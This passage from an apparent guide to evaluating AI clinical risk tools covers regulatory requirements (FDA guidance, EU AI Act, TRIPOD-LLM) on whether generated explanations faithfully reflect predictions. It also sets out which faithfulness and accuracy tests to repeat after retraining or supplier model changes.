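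A readable text may not be enough to meet this criterion, because the same guidance calls for recommendations based on information whose meaning the clinician could be expected to understand, and on inputs that don't leave out anything material. The invented tool arguably fails the first requirement, since "Lives alone" affects the predictor in a way that no clinician would guess from its meaning. A writer that passes on a judgement through its choice of facts would raise doubts about the second. To detect such problems, developers would need something like the paraphrase test or the tests for a hidden judgement.

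FDA doesn't name a test for whether the display correctly describes the model. It mentions that some developers may need usability testing, which can establish whether clinicians understand the display. A developer could therefore follow all the recommendations about plain language and still give clinicians a clear account of something that didn't affect the predicted risk.

It isn't clear whether the invented tool would be exempt. Its single predicted risk may fail the criterion on supporting a professional's decision, but FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one output is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. Its examples include software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant from the patient's characteristics and published evidence. However, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and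 Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, lists software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure as a device. That software uses measurements such as daily heart rate and supports urgent decisions, whereas the invented tool makes one prediction at discharge. The developer should ask FDA before assuming that either example applies. A tool that fails a criterion isn't banned, but it remains subject to FDA's oversight of devices.

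The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets related duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including medical-device software that needs an independent body's assessment before sale. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, and it mentions the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Neither article prescribes a test of whether an explanation matches what produced the prediction. Before buying a system, a European hospital should check the current timetable for these duties and how they fit with the separate law on medical devices.

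TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, is a checklist of what researchers should disclose when they study language models in health care. Good reporting would help the assessor, for instance by making clear which data the predictor received. But a reporting checklist doesn't set a standard that the system must meet, so researchers can complete one in full for a system whose text had no effect on its predictions.

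None of the three therefore requires a faithfulness test, and a hospital that wants one has to write it into the contract. The contract should let the assessor run the predictor on edited inputs. Without that access, the hospital can check whether the text is true but not whether it affected the prediction.

### Testing again after a change

Passing the tests applies only to the versions that the assessor recorded. Retraining can change how a predictor uses a sentence without changing its AUROC, so the hospital can't rely on a stable accuracy figure to tell it that the explanation still holds. Which tests need repeating depends on what changed:

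| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Writer retrained, or its prompt or underlying model replaced | All of them |
| Predictor retrained, with the writer unchanged | All except truth |
| New input added to the predictor | All except truth, starting with routes |
| Risks rescaled, with their order unchanged | Use of facts, hidden judgement and clinicians' decisions |
| Hospital's record system or note templates replaced | All except routes, unless the software that feeds the predictor also changed |

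If only the predictor changes, the writer still produces the same texts from the same records, so the truth test results remain valid. Rescaling the risks can't change an AUROC or reverse the direction in which an edit moves the risk, but it can shrink a change of 0.06 to 0.03, which is below the pass mark.

If the writer runs on a commercial supplier's servers, the supplier may replace the model without the hospital noticing. The contract should require notice of any change, and the software should store the exact text used to predict each risk, along with the version of the model that wrote it. The assessor can then run the same input again if a clinician questions a prediction months later.

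The assessor can keep a fixed set of perhaps 100 texts with prepared edits and run them automatically after every update, so that any sudden change from the previous version shows up quickly. This set can't replace a full test, because developers may eventually tune the system to it, deliberately or not. For the same reason, each full test also needs patients whose records nobody has used before.

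Predictions can also become inaccurate without any update. If the hospital starts arranging home visits for everyone who lives alone, those patients may return less often, and the phrase will no longer indicate the same risk as it did in the training data. The predictor will still respond to it in the same way, so the edit tests will pass, but the predictions will be too high. The hospital should therefore also check accuracy and calibration regularly, and repeat the truth test on recent patients at least once a year. The yearly interval is another proposal, and a hospital whose records or treatments change quickly should choose a shorter one.
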